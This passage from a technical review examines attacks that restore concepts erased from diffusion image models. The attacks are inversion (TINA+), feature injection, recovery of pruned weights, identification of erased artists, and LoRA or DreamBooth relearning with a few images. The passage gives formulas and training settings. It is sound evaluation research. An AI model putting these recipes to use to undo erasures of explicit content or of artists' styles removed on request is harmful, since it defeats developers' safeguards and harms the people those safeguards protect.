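The classifier figures cover only objects. For the three styles, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues relied on CLIP scores and example pictures. After UCE, Van Gogh's style reappeared when the base model had run just 5 of the 50 steps. The Task Vector model could still fill in the missing centre of *The Starry Night*. This is weak evidence that the style survived, because the hidden square was only about a fifth of the picture and a model never trained on Van Gogh could continue the brushwork around it.

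Destroying a model's ability to generate a concept seems to harm its other abilities more than steering it away from the concept does. The three methods that resisted the learned word also did the most damage to the generation of other objects. For a style, it is also unclear how much should be destroyed. The researchers ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch.

### Starting from a picture

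The learned word still enters through the prompt, so a defence can be trained against it. TINA+ leaves the prompt empty. It uses a sampler that adds no randomness, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. TINA+ takes a picture in the erased style, works backwards to the noise that would produce it, and has the erased model generate from that noise.

Going backwards is harder than it sounds. The noisier latent $z_t$ has to satisfy

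$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. The usual shortcut is to put $z_{t-1}$ into the network instead, but the small errors add up over 50 steps. TINA+ starts from the shortcut's answer and adjusts $z_t$ until the two sides agree.

This can work too well. The researchers found that even a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, could reproduce pictures of Taylor Swift. The latents on the way there were much too small, so TINA+ compares their squared length with the value that ordinary noising would give:

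$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2 = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the image signal left at step $t$, and $D$ is the number of values in the latent, which is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the clean latent has a squared length of 12,000 and half the signal is left, the expected value is 14,192. TINA+ penalises only values more than ten standard deviations below that, which in this case means below about 12,770. A face detector no longer recognised Swift in the three examples from the random network when the penalty was used.

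The researchers tested TINA+ on twelve erasure methods. Eight of them appear in the test on artistic style, which covers only Van Gogh. These are attack success rates in percent, next to those of UnlearnDiffAtk, the strongest of the five prompt-based attacks in the comparison:

| Erasure method | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| SPM | 88 | 74 |
| Concept Ablation | 77 | 72 |
| RECE | 64 | 72 |
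| MACE | 56 | 72 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56 | 70 |
| ESD | 32 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 46 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which were trained against adversarial prompts, look nearly perfect in the first column and much weaker in the second. The researchers take this as evidence that erasure cuts the link between text and image but leaves the model's visual knowledge of the concept intact.

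That conclusion is probably too strong for styles, because a network with random weights is an easy control to beat. People use inversion to edit real photographs that the model never trained on, so a model that had seen many painters but no Van Gogh might also rebuild a Van Gogh from the right noise. TINA+ also scores between 60% and 74% on seven of the eight methods, although the prompt-based attack shows that the methods differ a lot. Part of the score may therefore reflect how well any version of Stable Diffusion can rebuild a picture. A high TINA+ score needs a comparison with a control model, though a low score would be good evidence that the style is damaged.

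### Putting internal features back

Another kind of probe changes the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Shi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the base model at three places in the U-Net. They compared the base and erased models on matched prompts and picked the 30 features whose response to the target had weakened most. During generation, they added the base model's values for those features to the erased model. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

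A concept counted as recovered if the detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than in the control and a paired test confirmed the difference. Objects and explicit content met this standard in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and erasure method. Styles met it in only 5 of 19, all of them for Georges Seurat. Van Gogh's style came back in at most 15% of images. The Seurat result is uncertain because a check on two of the five cases showed that the detector's result was sensitive to a competing "pointillism" label.

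Shi and colleagues also tried adding the full average difference between the base model's activations with and without the style, instead of 30 selected features. This brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. A style probably spreads over many features, so a probe that uses only a few of them can miss a style that the erased model still has.

Positive results need caution too. The added values come from the base model and can make the concept appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the probe may produce some of the concept it seems to detect. The main results also use whichever of two settings scored better on the same test images. When the researchers fixed the probe in advance and tried new scenes, a cat erased with UCE returned in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the main results. Of the checks so far, this is the least useful for styles.

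### Filling in pruned weights

Some methods erase a concept by pruning, which means finding the weights that matter most for it and setting them to zero. The zeros stay in the published file, so anyone with the file can see which weights were pruned. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used the positions of these zeros to restore concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 without images, training or the weights' original values.

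The method relies on the finding that a missing weight's sign matters much more than its size. To guess the signs, it assumes that each weight matrix follows a fairly simple pattern, so the surviving weights can be used to infer the missing ones. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of every other. If one row is (2, −4) and the next is (3, ?), the missing weight must be −6, so its sign is negative. Real matrices are less regular, but the method still got more than 70% of the signs right. It keeps only its most confident guesses and gives each of those weights the size of the largest surviving weight in the same neuron. The procedure takes seven minutes.

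They tested five artists with 50 prompts each and measured CLIP similarity between image and prompt:

| Artist | Base model | After pruning | After restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Monet | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Picasso | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Leonardo da Vinci | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Dalí | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss in CLIP similarity is reversed for four artists, and half of it for Leonardo. But CLIP similarity also depends on how well the image matches the subject, so with prompts such as "Almond Blossoms by Vincent van Gogh", some of the gain may come from better blossoms rather than the artist's style. The evidence for objects is stronger. A classifier's recognition rate rises from 8% to 54%, compared with 93% for the base model.

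Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest replacing the pruned weights with small random numbers instead of zeros. If the numbers are too small, the pruned weights can still be identified, and if they are too large, the model gets worse. They tested this only on golf balls. A developer who has pruned a style should at least not publish a file with the zeros in it.

### Working out what a developer erased

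All these checks assume the tester knows which style to look for. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) shows that someone with both the base and the erased weights can identify the erased style. Its method, TRACER, compares the two sets of weights without generating images.

It works because an edit tends to point at the name it targets. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, Van Gogh was $(1, 0)$ and Monet $(0.6, 0.8)$. Erasing Van Gogh without preserving Monet changed the matrix by $\Delta W = (-0.91, 0)$. For a single name with embedding $c$, the share of the change that the name explains is

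$$\phi(c) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\, c\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2\,\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

This gives 1 for Van Gogh, 0.36 for Monet and 0 for the third painter at $(0, 1)$. TRACER combines such scores over all the changed matrices and corrects for directions that many words share. It picks the best candidate from a large vocabulary, then looks for the word that best explains what is left. A sharp drop in confidence marks the end of the list. The search takes seconds and is at least 133 times faster than the alternatives Deng and colleagues tried.

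If a developer edits a public model in response to removal requests, anyone can use this method to learn which artists probably made them. The developer can also use it to look for unintended changes. If Monet's name explains a large part of an edit meant for Van Gogh, the edit may have affected Monet's style too, which is worth testing.

### What the checks predict about LoRA

A failed check is a strong warning. Suppose a learned word brings the style back, and let $v$ be its vector after the text encoder and $c$ the vector for the artist's name. Adding

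$$\Delta W = \frac{W(v - c)\,c^T}{\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

to a key or value matrix $W$ gives $(W + \Delta W)\,c = Wv$, so the name now has the same effect as the learned word. This correction has rank 1. The text encoder also changes the vectors for later words in the prompt, so a full match may take a somewhat higher rank, but LoRA can make corrections of this kind easily. A style that a new word can reach is within easy reach of LoRA as well.

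A clean result shows only that the tested prompts, words and noises don't reproduce the style with the current weights, and LoRA changes the weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues that small adaptations could bring back a dormant concept but not a genuinely erased one, which would leave no usable traces. None of the checks can prove that no traces are left. STEREO withstood the prompt-based attack but failed against TINA+, and a LoRA adapter could restore the style in yet another way.

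A model can also pass the probes because erasure has damaged it more broadly. Gradient ascent did best on most of the probes, but the classifier recognised only 52% of the objects the model should still have been able to generate. The probes should therefore be run alongside a test of whether the model can still produce other artists' styles.

Even a model that has truly lost Van Gogh's style can learn it from a few paintings, so the useful measure is how much training it needs, and measuring that requires training the model.

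## Testing whether a few images and LoRA restore the style

The most direct way to measure how much training restores an erased style is to train the model on that style. A tester collects some pictures in the style, freezes the erased model's weights, trains a LoRA adapter on the pictures and prompts for the artist by name. An outsider trying to restore the style from the published weights would do much the same. *IMMA* (2023), an early paper on hardening, ran this test on eight artists' styles and tracked the results over successive passes through the training images.

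### Choosing images, captions and training settings

An outsider trying to restore the style would probably use real paintings. A tester who still has the base model can instead use images it generates, which shows whether the erased model can regain what the base model could do. Real paintings can also teach details that the base model never learned.

The number of training images varies widely between studies. Polowczyk and colleagues used six, and Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used four to eight in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) used a set of 2,000, but its run lasted only 100 steps with one image per step, so the adapter was trained on at most 100 of them.

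With so few images, variety probably matters as much as number. An adapter trained on six Van Gogh paintings of sunflowers could learn to draw sunflowers without learning his style, and a style classifier might well label the results as Van Goghs anyway. It's better to mix landscapes, portraits, interiors and still lifes.

Each caption should contain the artist's name, since the test is whether the name produces the style again. Polowczyk and colleagues gave every picture the same caption, "an image in the style of Van Gogh". The 2,000 pictures came from 200 prompts, which also described the subject. Captions that describe the subject are better for a style, because the adapter is then less likely to associate the name with olive trees instead of brushwork.

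Both studies used rank 4, which is enough to cancel UCE's rank-1 edit for a single artist. But ESD changes its matrices over many gradient steps, and the total change can have a much higher rank. If a style does not return at rank 4, the tester should try 16 or 32 before concluding that the erasure worked. Common LoRA software multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a setting and $r$ is the rank. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 while leaving $\alpha$ at 4 would cut this factor from 1 to 1/8, which could make the higher-rank adapter seem less able to restore the style.

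The scoring prompts should not appear among the training captions. Some should ask for subjects missing from the training images, and others should leave out the artist's name. An adapter trained only on Van Gogh paintings may apply his style to every image, and if every test prompt names him, this would look like a perfect recovery.

The main studies differ in how much of the model they train. Only some of them use LoRA:

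| Study | Model | Kind of training | Pictures | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polowczyk and colleagues (MemoRa) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LoRA, rank 4 | 6, expanded to 33 | 500 |
| *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LoRA, rank 4, on all attention layers of the U-Net | 2,000 from the base model | 100 |
| *Erased or Dormant?*, DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Direct updates to the U-Net | A small set showing the target | 500 |
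| *Erased or Dormant?*, reversed ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Direct updates to the U-Net's attention layers | None needed | About 200 |
| Jiang and colleagues (ReFLUX) | FLUX.1-dev | LoRA on text-side query and key matrices | 4–8 | 200 |
| Tae and colleagues (Concept Score Relearning) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Direct updates to the whole U-Net | 40 from the base model | 500 |
| Tae and colleagues (Concept Score Relearning) | FLUX.1-dev | Direct updates to 21% of the transformer | 40 from the base model | 200 |

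### MemoRa: six pictures and a rank-4 adapter

MemoRa, the method of Polowczyk and colleagues, needs the erased model and six pictures of the target, but not the base model. It first expands the six pictures to 33. The erased model adds noise to each picture by inversion, the backwards procedure that TINA+ also uses, and stops after 35 of the 50 steps. MemoRa then blends the noisy latents $z_1$ and $z_2$ of two pictures:

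$$z(u) = \frac{\sin((1-u)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,z_1 + \frac{\sin(u\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,z_2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the latents, and $u$ runs from 0 to 1. Very noisy latents of different pictures are nearly perpendicular. The plain average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71, so averaging would give the U-Net a latent with too little noise for that step. The formula keeps the length at 1. The erased model then denoises each blend into a finished picture. Three pairs with 11 blends each give the 33 training images. Polowczyk and colleagues found spherical blending only slightly better than plain averaging.

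LoRA training takes about 15 minutes. Polowczyk and colleagues tested three objects, using 50 prompts for each that the base model always gets right. The next table shows how often a classifier recognised a parachute before and after LoRA training, and the Knowledge Recovery Score (the share of the lost performance that returns) for all three objects. Forget-Me-Not retrains attention layers, and ScissorHands changes the weights most sensitive to the target.

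| Erasure method | Parachute before | Parachute after | Recovery, parachute | Recovery, church | Recovery, garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 96% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 48.2% |
| SalUn | 8% | 86% | 84.8% | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| ESD | 6% | 82% | 80.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% |
| SPM | 26% | 74% | 64.9% | 75.0% | 20.8% |
| EraseDiff | 4% | 54% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 6% | 4.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
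| ScissorHands | 2% | 2% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

A low rate before training is a poor predictor of the rate afterwards. SalUn, ESD, EraseDiff, AdvUnlearn and ScissorHands all started between 2% and 8% and ended between 2% and 86%. With ESD, the number of recognisable parachutes in 50 images rose from 3 to 41.

ScissorHands resisted relearning best, but it also badly damaged the model. Its FID on everyday captions was 69 after erasing parachutes and 106 after erasing churches, compared with 17 for the base model. LoRA training on churches lowered the 106 to 88, repairing some of the general damage, but brought back only one church in 50 images. Erasure that damages a model this much is not successful. AdvUnlearn is more impressive because its FID after erasing parachutes was only 17.8.

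### What MemoRa did to Van Gogh's style

Polowczyk and colleagues tested only one style, Van Gogh's. The classifier's top-3 rate barely changed for most methods. The last two columns show the rate when the UnlearnDiffAtk attack also searched for adversarial prompts.

| Erasure method | Before LoRA | After LoRA | Prompt attack, before LoRA | Prompt attack, after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16% | 28% | 76% | 82% |
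| Forget-Me-Not | 32% | 52% | 92% | 92% |
| SPM | 64% | 68% | 94% | 94% |
| UCE | 78% | 78% | 100% | 94% |
| Concept Ablation | 52% | 52% | 94% | 92% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 6% | 40% | 50% |

Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so ESD's gain is six more images, which could be due to chance. Only Forget-Me-Not's gain, from 16 images to 26, is unlikely to be. Polowczyk and colleagues nevertheless conclude from looking at the pictures that a few samples easily bring the style back. They suggest that the classifier struggles because the relearned paintings are so intense.

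That may be right, given how poorly the classifier did on generated images in other tests. But UCE, SPM and Concept Ablation had left the style in at least half the images, so LoRA had little to restore. MemoRa's numbers are strong evidence that objects return but weak evidence that Van Gogh's style does.

The adapter also lowered general image quality, raising FID on everyday captions by about 2 to 3.5 points for all six models. An outsider can avoid this by switching the adapter on only for Van Gogh prompts. Polowczyk and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of the erased and relearned models, which improved FID in a test on parachutes.

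### Short-term and long-term forgetting

Polowczyk and colleagues call an erasure short-term forgetting if the concept comes back quickly, and long-term forgetting if recovery is slow or fails. The label depends on both the method and the concept. SalUn's erasure of explicit content counted as long-term, for example, but 85% of the parachutes it erased came back.

They also propose that in short-term forgetting, the model keeps the concept's visual features but the prompt no longer triggers them, so LoRA only has to reconnect the two, whereas in long-term forgetting, the erasure has replaced the features and LoRA must teach them again. As evidence, they inverted pictures of an erased concept and found that ESD's model could largely rebuild them, while the reconstructions from MACE's model drifted away from the originals.

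The labels describe training outcomes, but the mechanism is still a hypothesis. Polowczyk and colleagues found that ESD and AdvUnlearn needed weight changes of about the same size to recover erased concepts, even though concepts erased with ESD returned far more easily. Long-term forgetting also covers two very different situations. ScissorHands damaged the whole model, while AdvUnlearn resisted relearning and left the model working normally.

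### A hundred steps are enough for Van Gogh

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* gives much stronger evidence on style. The base model generated ten pictures for each of 200 Van Gogh prompts, and the researchers trained a new adapter for each of six erased models at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. They measured the erasure rate, which is high when a detector rarely finds Van Gogh's style.

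After 100 steps, the erasure rate was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and the weight-pruning method ConceptPrune, so the detector found the style in at least four out of five images. CeFlune, a newer method, started with the best score, 99%, but fell to 6.5% after 50 steps and 0% after 100. AdvUnlearn began at 92% and still had 72.5% at the end. The researchers see this easy reversal as an advantage, because a developer may one day no longer have to erase the concept.

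In contrast, MemoRa gained nothing on UCE in five times as many steps. One likely reason is the training pictures. Here they came straight from the base model and covered 200 prompts. In MemoRa, the erased model redrew every picture from a noisy latent, which may have removed some of the style. The two studies also used different scoring prompts and possibly different detectors. Tests of how easily a style returns should therefore train on undamaged pictures, because a weak attack may make the erasure look stronger than it is.

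AdvUnlearn did well in both studies, but it erases styles by changing the text encoder, while the adapters in the 100-step test were in the U-Net and had to learn to respond to an altered encoding of the artist's name. To establish that such a model is robust, a relearning test should also swap in the public CLIP encoder, which would probably restore the style without any training.

### DreamBooth and reversed ESD

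*Erased or Dormant?* tests whether erased concepts return when training can change the model's own weights instead of a small adapter. It uses ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and the styles of five painters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tries two ways of restoring each one.

One is DreamBooth, which ties the target to a made-up word. A second loss term, on ordinary pictures of the same general class, keeps the model from forgetting everything else. The other runs ESD backwards, training the prediction for the target $c$ towards

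$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\big]$$

where $c^*$ is a broader anchor concept and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The plus sign adds the effect of the name instead of subtracting it.

The paper's notation does not make clear which model makes these predictions, and the choice changes the training target. In the earlier example, the base model predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and a fully trained ESD model predicted 0.1 with it. If the anchor gives 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 1, the base model's predictions give a target of 0.2 + (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.3, which undoes the erasure. The ESD model's predictions give a target of 0.2 + (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.1, so nothing would change. The near-complete recovery in the results suggests that the base model made the predictions. If so, the test shows that an erased model can copy the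 base model again, which is easier than relearning the style from images.

A classifier recognised the ten objects in 75% of the base model's images and 0.5% of ESD's. Reversed ESD raised ESD's rate to 77%, and DreamBooth raised it to 47%. After UCE, the rate was 11%, and it rose to 49% with reversed ESD and 58% with DreamBooth. Golf balls were an exception, as they appeared in 68.5% of images after UCE but only 15% after DreamBooth. The made-up word in the captions may have weakened the link to the real name, which is another reason to use the artist's name when testing a style.

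For the painters, the measure is CLIP similarity between the images and a phrase such as "a Picasso-style painting". The average was 0.219 for the base model and 0.093 after ESD. Reversed ESD brought it back to 0.217, almost exactly the original value. DreamBooth brought it to 0.666, three times the original. These are the scores for UCE:

| Model | Picasso | Van Gogh | Rembrandt | Andy Warhol | Caravaggio |
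|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.249 | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.233 |
| After UCE | 0.153 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
| UCE, then reversed ESD | 0.256 | 0.291 | 0.328 | 0.203 | 0.219 |
| UCE, then DreamBooth | 0.618 | 0.293 | 0.248 | 0.252 | 0.884 |

Every style scored higher after retraining, and nearly all scored higher than the base model. But a score three times the original doesn't mean the model is three times as good at the style. Caravaggio scored 0.971 after ESD and DreamBooth, close to the maximum of 1, while images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 score only about 0.31 against the captions that prompted them. Even a real Caravaggio would be very unlikely to reach 0.97 against a short phrase, so the DreamBooth scores may be on a different scale, such as a probability or a comparison between images. DreamBooth may also have overfitted, making the model reproduce the training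 pictures whatever the prompt, but this alone would not explain a score near 1.

Even the base model's score for Picasso differs between the two tests, at 0.296 for ESD and 0.249 for UCE. That gap is about half the drop in score that UCE caused. The scores are good evidence that the styles came back, but they don't show how faithfully they were restored.

DreamBooth took about 245 seconds and reversed ESD about 369 seconds on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Both timings are for one object, a cassette player, but the number of steps was fixed, so a style should take about as long.

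### ReFLUX: LoRA on a newer model

LoRA can also partly undo erasure in FLUX.1-dev. When Polowczyk and colleagues applied MemoRa to versions of the model with parachutes erased, the rate of generating parachutes rose from 0% to 61% of the base model's rate for the version erased with ESD, and from 35% to 59% for the one erased with UCE. Jiang and colleagues designed a separate method for FLUX, ReFLUX, and tested it on styles.

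They found that erasure methods on FLUX mostly work by lowering the attention that image positions pay to the target's words. ReFLUX raises it again. Simply maximising this attention fails, for a reason that the softmax function explains. If the target's word already receives a share $s$ of the attention, the gradient that would increase it further is $s(1-s)$. This is 0.25 at a share of one half but only 0.0099 at 99%. The share can never reach 1, so training keeps pushing the underlying scores upwards while the gradient fades, until the images fall apart. ReFLUX adds two terms to prevent this:

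$$L_{\text{attn}} = -\sum_{i \in T} W_i + \lambda_2 \lVert W \rVert_2^2 - \lambda_H \sum H(W)$$

Here $W$ is the attention map, $W_i$ is its column for word $i$, and $T$ contains the positions of the target's words. The squared term limits the size of the values. The entropy $H$ is high when attention is spread out, so the entropy term discourages the map from concentrating on one word.

A second loss resembles ESD's with the sign reversed, but applies to velocity instead of noise. A third uses the four to eight reference pictures to keep the rest of the picture stable. Jiang and colleagues say they generate the reference pictures from a prompt, while Tae and colleagues say ReFLUX trains on real pictures of the target. Training also shuffles the words of the prompt at every step, because an adapter trained on a fixed order learned to rely on the position of the target's name.

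The adapter is only 3.57 megabytes. After one training run, an outsider can use it with any prompt, whereas prompt-based attacks on FLUX can take more than 20 minutes per prompt.

Jiang and colleagues tested Van Gogh and Picasso with 50 prompts each. After Concept Ablation, ReFLUX raised the top-3 rate from 12% to 68% for Van Gogh and from 18% to 100% for Picasso. For Van Gogh, the rate reached only 22% after ESD and 28% after EraseAnything, compared with 90% and 74% for Picasso. The prompt-based attack did nearly as well in most cases, so much of the recovery needed no change to the weights.

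### Concept Score Relearning and the missing base rate

In September 2026, Tae and colleagues introduced Concept Score Relearning, which does not use LoRA and needs the base model. The base model first generates 40 pictures of the target. At each step, the method adds noise to a picture and asks the frozen base model for two predictions, one with the concept, $f(c)$, and one without, $f(\varnothing)$. It then trains the erased model's prediction for the concept towards

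$$f(\varnothing) + \eta\,\big[f(c) - f(\varnothing)\big]$$

with $\eta = 3$. For the base model that predicts 0.2 and 0.3, the target is 0.5. Matching the base model exactly would require only $\eta = 1$, so the method deliberately overshoots, and the result may show more of the style than the base model ever did. It takes about 2.4 minutes per concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 minutes on FLUX.1-dev, using one A100.

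This test is harsher than any an outsider could run on a private model, but a developer can run it before release to see how little training would undo the erasure in a bad case.

The table gives top-3 rates on FLUX.1-dev. Tae and colleagues also ran ReFLUX themselves.

| Style and erasure method | Erased model | ReFLUX, run by Jiang and colleagues | ReFLUX, run by Tae and colleagues | Concept Score Relearning |
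|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD | 0–2% | 22% | 2% | 12% |
| Van Gogh, EraseAnything | 2% | 28% | 24% | 36% |
| Van Gogh, ConceptPrune | 14% | Not tested | 16% | 18% |
| Picasso, ESD | 10–12% | 90% | 6% | 44% |
| Picasso, EraseAnything | 12–14% | 74% | 16% | 90% |
| Picasso, ConceptPrune | 10% | Not tested | 6% | 86% |

The two runs of ReFLUX gave very different results. After ESD, Jiang and colleagues recovered Picasso's style in 90% of images, while Tae and colleagues recovered it in 6%, fewer than before they trained the adapter. The erased models started from similar rates, so the gap probably comes from differences in how the teams trained the adapter. If one team fails to relearn a style, that is therefore weak evidence that the erasure will hold.

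It is also hard to tell how complete the recovery was. Tae and colleagues report that their classifier never ranked Van Gogh or Picasso first for images from the original FLUX.1-dev, so they dropped the top-1 rate. But they don't give the original model's top-3 rate. If that rate was about 36% for Van Gogh, Concept Score Relearning completely reversed EraseAnything's erasure, but if it was 90%, most of the style is still missing. Without this rate, nobody can calculate a Knowledge Recovery Score.

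Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave up both styles more readily. Tae and colleagues report these top-3 rates for it:

| Style and erasure method | Erased model | ReFLUX, adapted | Concept Score Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ESD | 4% | 38% | 36% |
| Van Gogh, EraseAnything | 12% | 70% | 76% |
| Van Gogh, ConceptPrune | 12% | 32% | 34% |
| Picasso, ESD | 6% | 78% | 84% |
| Picasso, EraseAnything | 16% | 84% | 96% |
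| Picasso, ConceptPrune | 26% | 34% | 76% |

To adapt ReFLUX, Tae and colleagues moved the LoRA to the key and query matrices of cross-attention and switched off the reversed-ESD loss and the attention regularisation, which destabilised training. The result seems close to plain LoRA training on a few pictures of the style. For Van Gogh, it came within six points of Concept Score Relearning, which retrains the whole U-Net using the base model, so a small adapter may be enough, at least for this style.

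Human judges saw less difference than the classifier did. Twenty people rated how clearly the erased concept had returned in pairs of images from ReFLUX and Concept Score Relearning, without knowing which method made which image. ReFLUX averaged 4.52 out of 5 and Concept Score Relearning 4.62, a difference well within the spread of the ratings. But only 4 of the 20 comparisons involved artistic styles, so this is limited evidence about Van Gogh or Picasso.

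### How many images and steps to allow

Few experiments vary the number of pictures or steps separately, and those of Polowczyk and Tae used explicit content instead of styles. In MemoRa, training on one pair of pictures gave a higher recovery rate than training on three pairs (83% against 68%), but a worse FID (32 against 23). Six pairs did about the same as three. The one-pair result looks like overfitting, where the adapter makes nearly every image resemble its two examples. A tester who saw only the recovery rate would wrongly conclude that two pictures work best.

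For Concept Score Relearning, ten images worked about as well as 40 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while FLUX.1-dev needed all 40 to do well. Recovery on Stable Diffusion rose fairly steadily with more training steps, from 12% at 125 steps to 33% at 500. On FLUX it stayed near 20% up to 150 steps, then jumped to 38% at 200. Each figure comes from a single run, so the jump may partly be noise. Still, stopping the test at 150 steps would have underestimated how much training can restore.

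On Stable Diffusion, training only the cross-attention layers recovered about half as much as training the whole U-Net. An adapter on all the attention layers is a safer default than one on only the matrices that take text input, especially for ESD-u, whose changes are all outside cross-attention.

For a style, a sensible first run would use 10 to 20 varied paintings with full captions, rank 4 and 500 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. If the style is still missing, the tester should increase the number of paintings, the rank and the number of steps, and repeat the run with several seeds. Scoring every checkpoint shows when the style returns and when the adapter starts to overfit. A fair comparison of two erasure methods uses the same paintings and the same number of training steps for both, because 50 extra steps can change the result.

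## Telling recovery of an old style from learning a new one

Suppose ten Van Gogh paintings and 500 steps of LoRA training bring his style back to an erased model. The model may have learned the style anew rather than recovered it from its weights, since people mostly use LoRA to teach models new styles. For example, fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs* is a collection of 1,503 style adapters for one image model, and its maker trained some of them on about 5 images and others on about 10. The maker says results this good from so little training were very hard to get on earlier models, so a successful relearning test probably becomes weaker evidence that the style survived erasure as models improve.

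Suppose LoRA training succeeds 95% of the time if the style is still in the weights and 90% of the time if it is completely gone. A tester who starts out 50% confident that the style survived should be only 51% confident after a success. The test is informative only if LoRA usually fails on models that lack the style.

### A model trained almost without art

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, came close to measuring how often it fails. They trained Blank Canvas Diffusion, a model with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4, on about 9 million captioned photographs. They dropped every image whose caption contained a word such as "painting" or "mosaic", and every image that CLIP scored as similar to such words. They also replaced CLIP's text encoder with BERT, a language model that may know facts about painters but was trained only on text.

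The filter worked well but missed some art. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of the remaining images and found 71 with some kind of art. Most were sculptures, logos or installations, and none were paintings. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 65,000 such images.

Ren and colleagues then picked 17 painters and trained one LoRA adapter for each, on 9 to 50 paintings, for 1,000 steps. Each caption described the picture and ended with "in the style of" a made-up word. The loss had two parts:

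$$L = \lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(z_t, c^+, t) - \epsilon\rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ are the frozen weights, $\theta'$ is the adapter, $c^+$ is the full caption and $c$ is the caption without the style phrase. The first part teaches the style, and the second keeps the model's behaviour unchanged when the prompt doesn't include the style phrase. Without the second part, the style score in a picture-restyling test fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

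The adapters worked. With them, the art-free model averaged 0.34 on CSD, the style-similarity measure, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artists' names. In a user study, 76.2% of participants thought the art-free model matched the style better. These CSD scores are low, but Ren and colleagues compare each image with individual paintings instead of an averaged prototype, so the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 don't apply.

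A fairer comparison uses the same kind of adapter on both models. In a test on five artists, the adapter scored 0.35 on the art-free model and 0.21 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The art-free model may have scored higher only because the adapter's settings suited it better, but this test gives no sign that training on millions of artworks helped Stable Diffusion.

A rank-1 adapter was also enough to teach the art-free model a style, and in the restyling test it got a higher style score than a rank-64 adapter (0.29 against 0.21). This is a counterexample, at least for styles, to the common argument that an erased concept must still be in the model if such a small correction can bring it back.

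Methods that don't change the weights did much worse on the art-free model. Textual inversion failed to produce Van Gogh's style from the same paintings that worked for LoRA. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture during generation, scored 0.43 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.12 on the art-free model. These methods seem to depend on what the model has already learned about art. The learned words that Pham and colleagues used to bring styles back are therefore better evidence that traces of a style remain in a model than a successful LoRA run is. The support for this is thin, though, because Ren and colleagues show textual inversion failing only for Van Gogh and only with example pictures.

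### Arguments that the style was still there

One reply to the objection is that erased models recover too quickly to be learning from scratch. In the 100-step test from *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, each adapter trained on at most 100 pictures. Ren and colleagues' adapters trained on five pictures at a time for 1,000 steps, which is 5,000 pictures counting repeats, or at least fifty times as many. But Ren and colleagues report no scores from early in training, so their adapters may have learned the styles long before the end.

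Recovery also varies between erasure methods. After the same MemoRa training, most parachutes erased with SalUn came back, but almost none erased with ScissorHands did. If the adapter were simply teaching the model about parachutes, the erasure method shouldn't matter so much. But ScissorHands badly damaged the model, and a badly damaged model is probably worse at learning anything.

Polowczyk and colleagues also point out that after MemoRa, images of parachutes closely resemble the base model's images from the same seeds. The few other parachute pictures used to train an adapter contain no information about those particular images, so the resemblance is decent evidence that, for objects, the model is recovering the old concept rather than learning a new one. However, some of the resemblance comes from the shared seed and from the many weights that erasure hardly changed.

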